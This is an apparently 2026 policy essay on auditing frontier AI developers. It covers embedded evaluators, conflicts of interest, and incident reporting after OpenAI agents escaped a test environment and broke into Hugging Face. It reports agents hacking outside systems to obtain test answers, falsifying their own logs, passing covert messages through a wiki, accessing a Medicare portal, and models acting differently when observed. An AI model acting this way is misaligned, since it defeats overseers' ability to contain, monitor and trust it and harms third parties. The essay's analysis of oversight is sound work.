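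UK AISI tests models' hacking ability on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model has to attack from start to finish. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. A public body can therefore test new versions within weeks of one another, at least when the company cooperates and the test already exists. But ten attempts per version are too few to show that the newer one is better. If both were equally capable, chance would split the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time.

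The three successes in April were enough to prove that the model could carry out the whole attack. Proving that a model lacks a property is much harder. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as evidence that a capability is present, and often as evidence about bias or robustness, but not as evidence that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive. For those claims, they want evaluators to look inside the model as well.

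Testers can look inside a model with linear probes, simple classifiers that read its internal activity while it works. In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If deception were rare, most flagged answers would still be honest. Suppose 1 in 10,000 answers is deceptive and a probe catches 97% of the deceptive ones. In a million answers, it would correctly flag 97 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged answers would be deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu concede that such methods are not yet mature enough to settle the question alone. Testers who have only API access also can't use them.

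Even the behaviour that auditors can observe can mislead them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, that kept the tasks the same but changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but when users seemed to work for AI companies, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. A model could likewise treat an auditor differently from a customer, and the auditor might find no trace of it.

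Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, recommends sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that this doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. Both are probably right, which is a reason to combine deliberate tests with records of real use.

Tests can also exaggerate a danger. In 2025 UK AISI criticised many tests of whether models scheme, or secretly pursue aims that their developers don't want. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute complained of anecdotal evidence, missing control conditions and exaggerated interpretations. One Anthropic experiment made headlines because models resorted to blackmail, but the researchers had tried repeatedly to make them do so. Defenders say the tests show what a model can do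 in some circumstances, even if they don't show that it will. The criticism was useful partly because UK AISI doesn't sell models or audits.

### Regulatory markets and the first state laws

Governments can get more testing done by licensing private firms to do it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a full system of this kind in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It would work in four steps:

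1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators whose methods can achieve that outcome.
3. Each company has to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government checks the regulators and withdraws the licence of any that fail to deliver.

Competition should reward regulators that find cheaper and better methods, and private firms can pay salaries that governments usually can't. The first step is the hardest for frontier AI. A government can set a target for car accidents and count them, but it can't wait for several AI catastrophes to learn whether a regulator is effective. It would therefore have to judge regulators by test results, which have the limits described above. The third step lets a company look for the most lenient regulator, so the system depends heavily on the fourth.

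Kalkar and colleagues compare several American states that have adopted parts of this idea. California's SB 813 allows the state's Government Operations Agency to designate IVOs that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Organisations need this designation by 2028 to act as IVOs. AB 1405 creates a registry that AI auditors must join by 2029. No developer has to use either group, so California regulates audit providers without creating demand for them. Illinois requires annual audits from 2028, but auditors need only be competent and financially independent of the developer. A developer could combine the two systems by hiring a California-designated IVO for its Illinois audit.

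Connecticut's HB 5222, which passed in May 2026, offers companies a different incentive. The state's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs for a pilot, and they will assess AI systems against standards the state sets. Taking part is voluntary, but a verified company can gain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which may attract companies that worry about lawsuits. However, a careless verification could weaken the case of someone the system really did harm.

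Virginia has asked a commission to study whether IVOs would be useful. A bill in Ohio would let the state withdraw an IVO's licence if its methods become obsolete, which is sensible because a test can be out of date within months.

### Three designs for an audit

None of these state laws settles in detail what an auditor may see or publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, based on how strong a conclusion an audit can support. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which corresponds to the best current practice, for frontier developers in general. They want the leading developers to reach the second soon, which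 requires more confidential information and a review of the whole company. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. Publishing each audit's level would make it harder for a company to present a short test as a thorough audit.

The three papers mostly agree, but Charnock and colleagues focus on evaluators who work inside a developer's offices, while Kalkar and colleagues design a system that would also cover businesses that use AI.

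| | Brundage and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Confidential information about models, training and company decisions, plus staff interviews | The same access as employees who do similar risk work | Whatever the evaluator's plan requires, if an oversight body finds it proportionate |
| Timing | Periodic deep reviews, automated monitoring, and extra reviews after major changes | Continuous, with targeted investigations after serious incidents | Checks on a specific version and use, continuing after deployment |
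| Publication | A public report, shortened or redacted if necessary, and a full one for the board | A detailed public report at least every quarter | A public statement of the result and its limits, and a full report for the oversight body |
| Disputes | The company can correct factual errors | The company must give reasons for refusing access, and serious concerns go to its board | An arbitration authority makes a binding decision on access |

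Kalkar and colleagues also propose that an evaluator who can't get the necessary information should be able to report that the evidence was insufficient, and should say what was missing. Otherwise a company might do better by hiding a weakness than by letting the evaluator find it.

Chiodo says that auditors mainly need access to people, and that giving them a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. He also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. If he is right, the shortage of qualified people will limit the number of audits more than any shortage of money.

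### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised that outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, which goes well beyond testing through an API. Small trials had already taken place at both companies.

| 2026 | Evaluator and company | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| March | METR at Anthropic | One person tests part of the monitoring of internal AI agents for three weeks |
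| July–August | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | One person from each tests the monitoring of internal agents for three weeks |
| September | Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Anthropic names it as its first embedded evaluator |
| October | METR at Anthropic | Six people receive access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams |
| November | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert controls |
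| November | Transluce at OpenAI | A six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| November | METR at OpenAI | A search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| November | Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Both early trials found security weaknesses that the companies had missed, which is good evidence that inside access helps. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the testers at OpenAI examined internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff. They could not have done any of this through an API.

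In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. It has come close to keeping this promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the company gave the METR team office space, company hardware and internal tools.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI calls the four groups pilot assessors, and each has an agreed subject. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers intended. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers training and internal deployment as well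 as tests, so Apollo will have some of the evidence that Seth and Sankarapu consider missing from ordinary evaluations.

The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of groups but argues that OpenAI has not given them the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. The pilots are short, and the evaluators can't use the company's internal messaging and are limited in whom they can talk to. None of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's review is narrower than METR had proposed. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, says he saw outside evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had promised much more. Zvi is right that the published terms don't fulfill the promise, though METR and Transluce may get broader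 access in later assessments.

### The dispute over publication

Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised that evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. But two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports.

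OpenAI also told Reuters that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions, but in the summer trial METR and Redwood could not do so independently. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

Anthropic has since created three levels of evaluator, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. METR is the only evaluator at the top level. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information from METR's reports, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

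Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's November review of the company's internal data, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what evidence is missing, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

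Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. That reason is commercial, but the redactions may also serve the public interest. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leader takes less care as its lead shrinks, so a report that helped rivals catch up could make the race more dangerous. Evaluators can also be targets for theft. METR's *Updates* mention two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of an API key for public models, though METR believes nobody gained access to sensitive information.

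Kalkar and colleagues' proposal would ease this conflict because the full report would go to an oversight body and, where necessary, to a regulator or court. The public would get a summary, which an official with no stake in the company could check against the evidence. Under a voluntary arrangement, no official has a right to the full report.

Zvi quotes a rule in OpenAI's agreement with Apollo that bars Apollo from publishing what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from careless remarks and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over evidence from its own staff. Apollo can still say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

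### Whether auditors go easy on the companies

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and risky mortgage securities ended up with excellent ratings. Kalkar and colleagues fear the same from AI auditors. The incentive can be written as a simple inequality. An auditor gains from being lenient when

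p × V > c × L

where V is the value of future work for the company, p is the increase in the chance of losing that work if the auditor is strict, c is the chance that someone exposes a lenient report and L is what exposure would cost the auditor.

Suppose the future work is worth $20 million to the auditor and a strict report makes losing it 30 percentage points more likely. Leniency is then worth $6 million. To deter leniency, exposure would have to cost the auditor more than $120 million if the chance of being exposed is 5%, but only more than $12 million if the chance is 50%.

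The evidence so far is mixed. METR's *Featured Research* says that the organisation takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR (2026) concluded in May that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the report's use of a staff survey. Anthropic nonetheless gave METR its highest level of access five months later.

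But an evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. After METR and Redwood investigated OpenAI's agents in August, they said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. According to Reuters, this worry affected their judgment as they drafted, edited and redacted their report, although they stood by the findings. Here V is the value of future access, which may be worth more than any fee to a nonprofit that studies frontier models.

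Other evaluators have more conventional conflicts of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, evaluators had said that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion earlier in 2026, and Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025, according to a report by The Information summarised in IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*. Goodfire also hopes to sell its technology to several developers, so it is closer to a supplier than to an auditor, however good its work for OpenAI may be.

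Chiodo warns that evaluators who join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise them, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Anthropic compares its system to banking, where supervisors place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because those inspectors work for an authority that can penalise the bank.

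Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring AI companies to pay into a common fund, much as drug companies pay fees towards the US regulator's review of their products. A separate administrator would choose and pay each auditor. If the company has no say in who gets the next assignment, auditors have little or no commercial reason to be lenient. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would instead have frontier companies set up a fund through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. That could start sooner, but companies could threaten to stop contributing because their payments would be voluntary.

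Assigning auditors works less well when there are few to choose from. Kalkar and colleagues note that qualified evaluators are scarce and often share professional and social circles with the companies' staff. An administrator might have to choose between an expert with friends at the company and an outsider who doesn't understand the system. It could assign a mixed team, but that would occupy more of the few experts available.

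Making auditors liable for negligent reports raises L. But a small nonprofit could not pay $120 million, and good auditors who fear ruin might avoid the most dangerous systems or qualify every conclusion. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for evaluators who act in good faith and follow established practice. Careless or dishonest evaluators would still be liable.

**Public re-testing.** The chance of exposure, c, rises if someone regularly repeats the audits. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve part of the fund for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original auditor could veto. The body that designates IVOs would also inspect a random sample of audits, along with those that are especially important or attract credible complaints. Auditors would need to record their methods carefully. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's ISED, recommends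 disclosing enough for others to repeat an evaluation where feasible.

Re-testing is probably the most useful of these remedies for measurable abilities. If an auditor reports that a model can't complete an attack and UK AISI then watches it succeed, the auditor was clearly wrong. Re-testing helps much less with hidden objectives, because when no test can settle whether a model has one, a second auditor can rarely prove the first wrong. So c stays low for some of the most important claims. Pooled fees and assigned auditors matter more for those claims, since they remove the commercial reason to be lenient even when nobody can detect leniency.

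### Dividing the work

Private evaluators are the better choice for long assessments inside a company. They can recruit specialists quickly, try competing methods and keep a team in place as models change. METR could afford to expand after it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, several times the initial American budget for CAISI's predecessor. Few other evaluators have similar support, so a system that relied on donations would offer little choice of evaluator.

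A public authority should decide which risks require an audit and what counts as a pass, because those decisions determine how much danger other people have to accept. It should also decide who qualifies as an auditor, which the EU has been late to do. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators, but the European Commission was still asking experts in June what independence and qualifications should mean (*Call for participants*, 2026). Public institutes can help with the technical side. AISI (2026) reports that an international network of them has completed its first guidance on good practice for outside evaluators.

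Kalkar and colleagues argue that the body that approves auditors should not carry out evaluations itself, since it might be reluctant to criticise its own methods. UK AISI and CAISI are therefore better suited to re-testing models than to approving auditors. They can also run tests that depend on classified information, and they don't rely on developers' fees. But they need a developer's permission to test its models, so a developer that expects an embarrassing result can refuse. A legal right to test frontier models would fix that without requiring the institutes to replace private auditors or judge every release.

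## The response to the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks to measure how well they could hack.

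So many bodies responded to the breach that it allows a direct comparison of their speed. The table counts from 11 July.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were responsible | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly | 10 |
| August | Alabama's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI | 21 to 51 |
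| 10 August | A California legislative committee holds a hearing | 30 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in some training | 38 |
| 24 August | The European Commission sends its first formal requests to AI companies | 44 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs | 46 |
| By 9 September | California's attorney general announces an investigation | 60 at most |
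| 9 September | A US Senate subcommittee writes to OpenAI | 60 |
| 30 September | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an industry-wide probe | 81 |
| 6 November | The European Commission asks OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents | 118 |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI had also noticed unusual activity but didn't know at first where it had led. It found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

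Under Liu's test, a formal regulatory review ends a governance lag, so this lag lasted at most 44 days, about a third of the doubling time at the rate since GPT-4. Alabama may have been faster. Its attorney general, Steve Marshall, didn't need an AI law because he is examining whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight broke the state's consumer-protection laws, as Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. But a review only starts the process, and none of the official steps in the table was a penalty or an order to change how OpenAI tests its models.

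Axios reported that the FTC's probe was already under way when OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the 81 days show when the public could be sure of the probe, not how quickly the agency reacted. The breach also led to a lawsuit, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

In early September, the legislators who wrote the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, three of the few such laws in the country, asked AI companies to agree among themselves on a slower pace. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes their reason, which was that progress in AI "is likely to exceed the current speed of government action".

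### What the outside investigators could examine

Most of what the public knows about the breach comes from 37 pages published by OpenAI and 91 published by METR and Redwood, the two organisations it invited in. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR and Redwood staff spent six days at OpenAI's offices but couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had too much material to analyse themselves, so they had to leave much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

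OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July, while the San Francisco news site Mission Local gives it as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude May, when OpenAI first detected irregular activity. The investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well it had investigated the incident and fixed the problems.

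In its own report, OpenAI admits that it missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called it reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour. He gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. But his letter was a request, and Mission Local reported in September that members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail".

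The investigators took about six weeks to establish what the agents did, which is fast for an incident of this complexity. They didn't find out what OpenAI's managers knew beforehand, and that will probably take someone with the power to compel documents and testimony.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

California's SB 53 had been in force for six months at the time of the breach. At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had been hurt, and the theft of test answers fell far short of the law's definition of catastrophic harm. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that the threshold was partly a legislative choice, because late amendments had narrowed some categories of reportable incident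 to those that actually cause harm.

One category covers a model deceiving its developer. It doesn't require harm, but it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed the test to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI. It is therefore reasonable to argue that the exemption for tests didn't apply, and that whether OpenAI had to report the incident depended on whether the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk. That is a hard question to leave to OpenAI, since it is the company that would have to file the report.

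Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He may be right, since the bill covered some unrequested behaviour that raised the risk of critical harm. Its 72-hour reporting deadline would have done little to speed up disclosure of the break-in, because OpenAI went public a day after identifying its agents. A broader reporting duty would have been more useful in May or June, if it had brought the earlier warning signs to the state's attention.

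A duty to report probably did apply in Europe. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If the five days began when OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, it had until 25 July. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI told the Commission before its public disclosure on 21 July, so its first notice would have been in time. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen later confirmed that OpenAI had reported its incidents as the Act requires, according to ECO.

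OpenAI reported the break-in even though the Commission could not yet have fined it for not reporting it. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, three weeks after the break-in. OpenAI may have wanted good relations with an office that was about to become more powerful, so its conduct doesn't show that companies will report when they expect no consequences.

### Laws written for released products

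The European and Californian rules both leave gaps for models under test, but for different reasons.

The difficulty in applying the AI Act is deciding whether a model is on the market. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model mainly responsible as a research model that the company used only internally. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing but will apply them if a model gets out and affects the EU market, which he said had happened at Hugging Face.

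This interpretation would let the Commission demand a report afterwards. But the Act's safety duties wouldn't cover the test environment, which was the part that failed, because they would begin only once the barriers had broken. The Code's commitment on serious incidents, like its security rules, covers a model's whole life cycle, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. However, a company that hasn't signed the Code could base its argument on the Act alone.

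The Commission could also argue that at least one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was already a product at the time. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that GPT-5.6 Sol was among those models, and the company had launched it for selected customers in June. The argument depends on whether that launch, or the wider one in July, put Sol on the European market before the break-in. A court would then have to decide whether the duties extend to a version with its filters removed.

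California's law does cover activity inside the company, and Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) notes that each incident report must say whether internal use was involved. But the law's definition of an incident leaves a gap. The legislature seems to have had mainly released products in mind, since its findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), describe incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts".

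Even legislators can't easily tell how well California's system works. The state's portal accepts confidential reports from both developers and the public, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If the committee's chair doesn't know, the confidentiality probably goes too far.

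### The Medicare case and other incidents

On 18 June, more than three weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this by August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| From the first access to OpenAI's public statement or its report to the government | 10 days | 84 days |
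| From then to the first legislative hearing | 20 days (California) | 26 days (Australia) |

Once they could know what had happened, the two legislatures took about the same time to hold a hearing. Nearly all of the difference in their timing arose before then. OpenAI itself didn't know for some of the 84 days, but between 10 and 40 of them passed after it found out, depending on when in August that was. Even 10 days is twice as long as the EU's Code allows for reporting a cybersecurity breach.

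OpenAI was also slow in another case. In the spring its agents took over a disused German wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts there over two months to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found the posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, although its leadership had known for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited by The Next Web. The company later filed a report with the Commission, which won't say when the report arrived. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable damage, so it isn't clear that either of the Code's deadlines applied.

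Other developers have had similar trouble. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Meta has disclosed unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Virkkunen has named Google DeepMind and some independent evaluators among those that lost control of agents, according to Punto Informatico. A test also led Anthropic's agents to submit 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, though this did much less damage. According to MeriTalk, Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, rejected the idea that an agent's independence excuses its developer, saying, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

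### What these cases say about unreported incidents

In July, KQED pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and warned that other companies' silence didn't mean they had none. Within three months, Meta and Google had disclosed some too. The warning was sound, but nobody knows how many other incidents companies have missed or kept to themselves.

A simple formula shows how wide the uncertainty is. Suppose N incidents happen, companies notice a share d of them, and they disclose a share r of those they notice. The public then learns of

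N × d × r

incidents. If the public knows of ten, and companies notice 90% and disclose 90% of those, there were about 12 in all. If both shares are 30%, there were about 111. The known cases fit either possibility.

A duty to report raises r but not d. No reporting system would have captured the wiki until someone noticed it, and the people who noticed it didn't work for OpenAI or a regulator. A reporting rule therefore needs a monitoring rule as well, so that a developer can't comply by not looking for incidents.

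### Reporting rules in aviation and cybersecurity

Older industries have had to decide what operators must report when no serious harm has occurred. American airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent investigator, of certain dangerous events, such as a flight control failure, even if the aircraft lands safely. Under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, an incident can also be reportable because of the disruption it could have caused.

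| Rules | Incidents without serious harm | Deadline for the first notice |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Few, mainly deception that materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| EU Code of Practice | Cybersecurity breaches, but no clear deadline for misbehaviour without consequences | 5 days for a breach, 15 for other serious incidents |
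| NIS2 | Incidents capable of causing severe disruption or considerable damage | 24 hours |
| US aviation | Listed events, including some equipment failures | Immediately |

Near misses are valuable because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. The irregular activity that OpenAI saw in May was a near miss. If California or the Commission had known about it, they could have asked how OpenAI was isolating its tests, though they employ few specialists and might not have understood the answer.

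Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, so requiring them to report every instance would overwhelm the authorities and discourage testing. SB 53's exemption for some tests is a reasonable response, but a better rule would exempt whatever a model does inside an intact test environment. Developers would have to report when a model reaches a system it had no permission to use or defeats a barrier meant to contain it. This rule would require reports of the incidents involving Hugging Face, Medicare, the wiki and the visa applications.

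OpenAI made a narrower proposal in August, when it asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This is a real concession from a company that opposed SB 1047, and it addresses developers' failure to look for such conduct. But it might miss the visa applications and the wiki, where the agents misused a website without necessarily reaching anything confidential. OpenAI also told Reuters that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to PYMNTS. That reasonably explains some confusion about format and deadlines, but not why the Australian government had to wait until September.

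Cybersecurity law usually requires the victim to report a breach. That works for ordinary data theft, but Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it, so it could describe only part of what had happened, and OpenAI had the rest of the information. If both companies had to report to the same authority within a day or two of noticing something wrong, that authority might connect the two accounts even if the companies never spoke to each other.

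Aviation also protects people who report mistakes. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports to a system run by NASA, and the regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. American law also bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Similar protection could help with AI, since OpenAI now faces several investigations into an incident it described publicly, and other developers may conclude that they are better off disclosing less. The protection should not extend to a company that ignored earlier warnings. It may also work less well than in aviation, because crew, controllers and passengers can all notice a near miss, while an escape from a test environment may be known only to a few employees who own shares in the company.

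Independent investigation is the part of the aviation system that AI lacks most. The NTSB can't fine an airline or ground its aircraft, but it decides what to investigate and can demand the records. METR and Redwood, by contrast, had to accept OpenAI's terms. An AI investigator would also need the equivalent of a flight recorder, a log of each agent's actions that the agent can't change. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own records, so a legal right to see the logs would be of little use without a duty to protect them.

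Reports need not become public at once. Early publication could reveal a software flaw that has not been repaired, like the previously unknown one OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet. A developer could first tell the authority and the affected organisation in confidence, then publish an account once the flaw is repaired or a set period has passed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how California should carry out SB 53, argues that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It treats the sorting of incoming reports as one of the early decisions that will shape the system for years. To sort them, California's emergency office will need people who can tell a harmless escape from an early sign of another break-in.

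## Bills in Congress for a federal AI regulator

A federal regulator could hire the specialists that state agencies lack and give them the power to act on what they find. By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had published three substantial bills to create such a regulator. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan had revised her FRONTIER Act. Democratic Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Democratic Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day in a release that the service also carried.

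### The bills that came first

In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed mandatory testing of AI models by the Department of Energy. Their bill would have required developers above a compute threshold to submit their models before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it already employs people who understand some of the worst risks.

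The three current bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department instead, as the Great American AI Act did in June 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that displaced state AI laws. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Trahan joined him because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Under the act's main safety provisions, described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and would have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A month-long violation could therefore have cost $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

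Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act, a pace that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, the July bill would have required large developers to undergo an annual audit of whether they followed their own safety frameworks. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would also have had to hire an IVO to judge whether the framework was good enough, a question the Illinois audits don't cover.

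The July bill also had a broader definition of a reportable incident than California's SB 53. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists "loss of control" without requiring that anyone be hurt, so the break-in at Hugging Face would probably have qualified. But the bill would have stopped states from passing new laws on some of the same subjects, and it gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised it on both points.

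Trahan's revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, whereas the earlier version would also have overridden stronger ones. The revision also expands incident reporting, according to Politico, as cited by Lau and colleagues. Obernolte, the original bill's Republican co-author, had not signed on to these changes by early December.

### How the three bills differ

The table draws mainly on Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

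| | FRONTIER (revised) | SAFE (draft) | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new office in the Commerce Department | CAISI, with the Commerce Secretary deciding whether to block a model | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests | Private IVOs | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Private IVOs |
| Power to block | Yes, for dangerous models | Yes, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Yes, by refusing approval |
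| Licence for models | No, and no binding federal safety standards | No, but models must meet federal safety standards | Yes, before release |
| Recursive self-improvement | Disclosure and audits | CAISI can limit the pace and require human oversight | No direct limit |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

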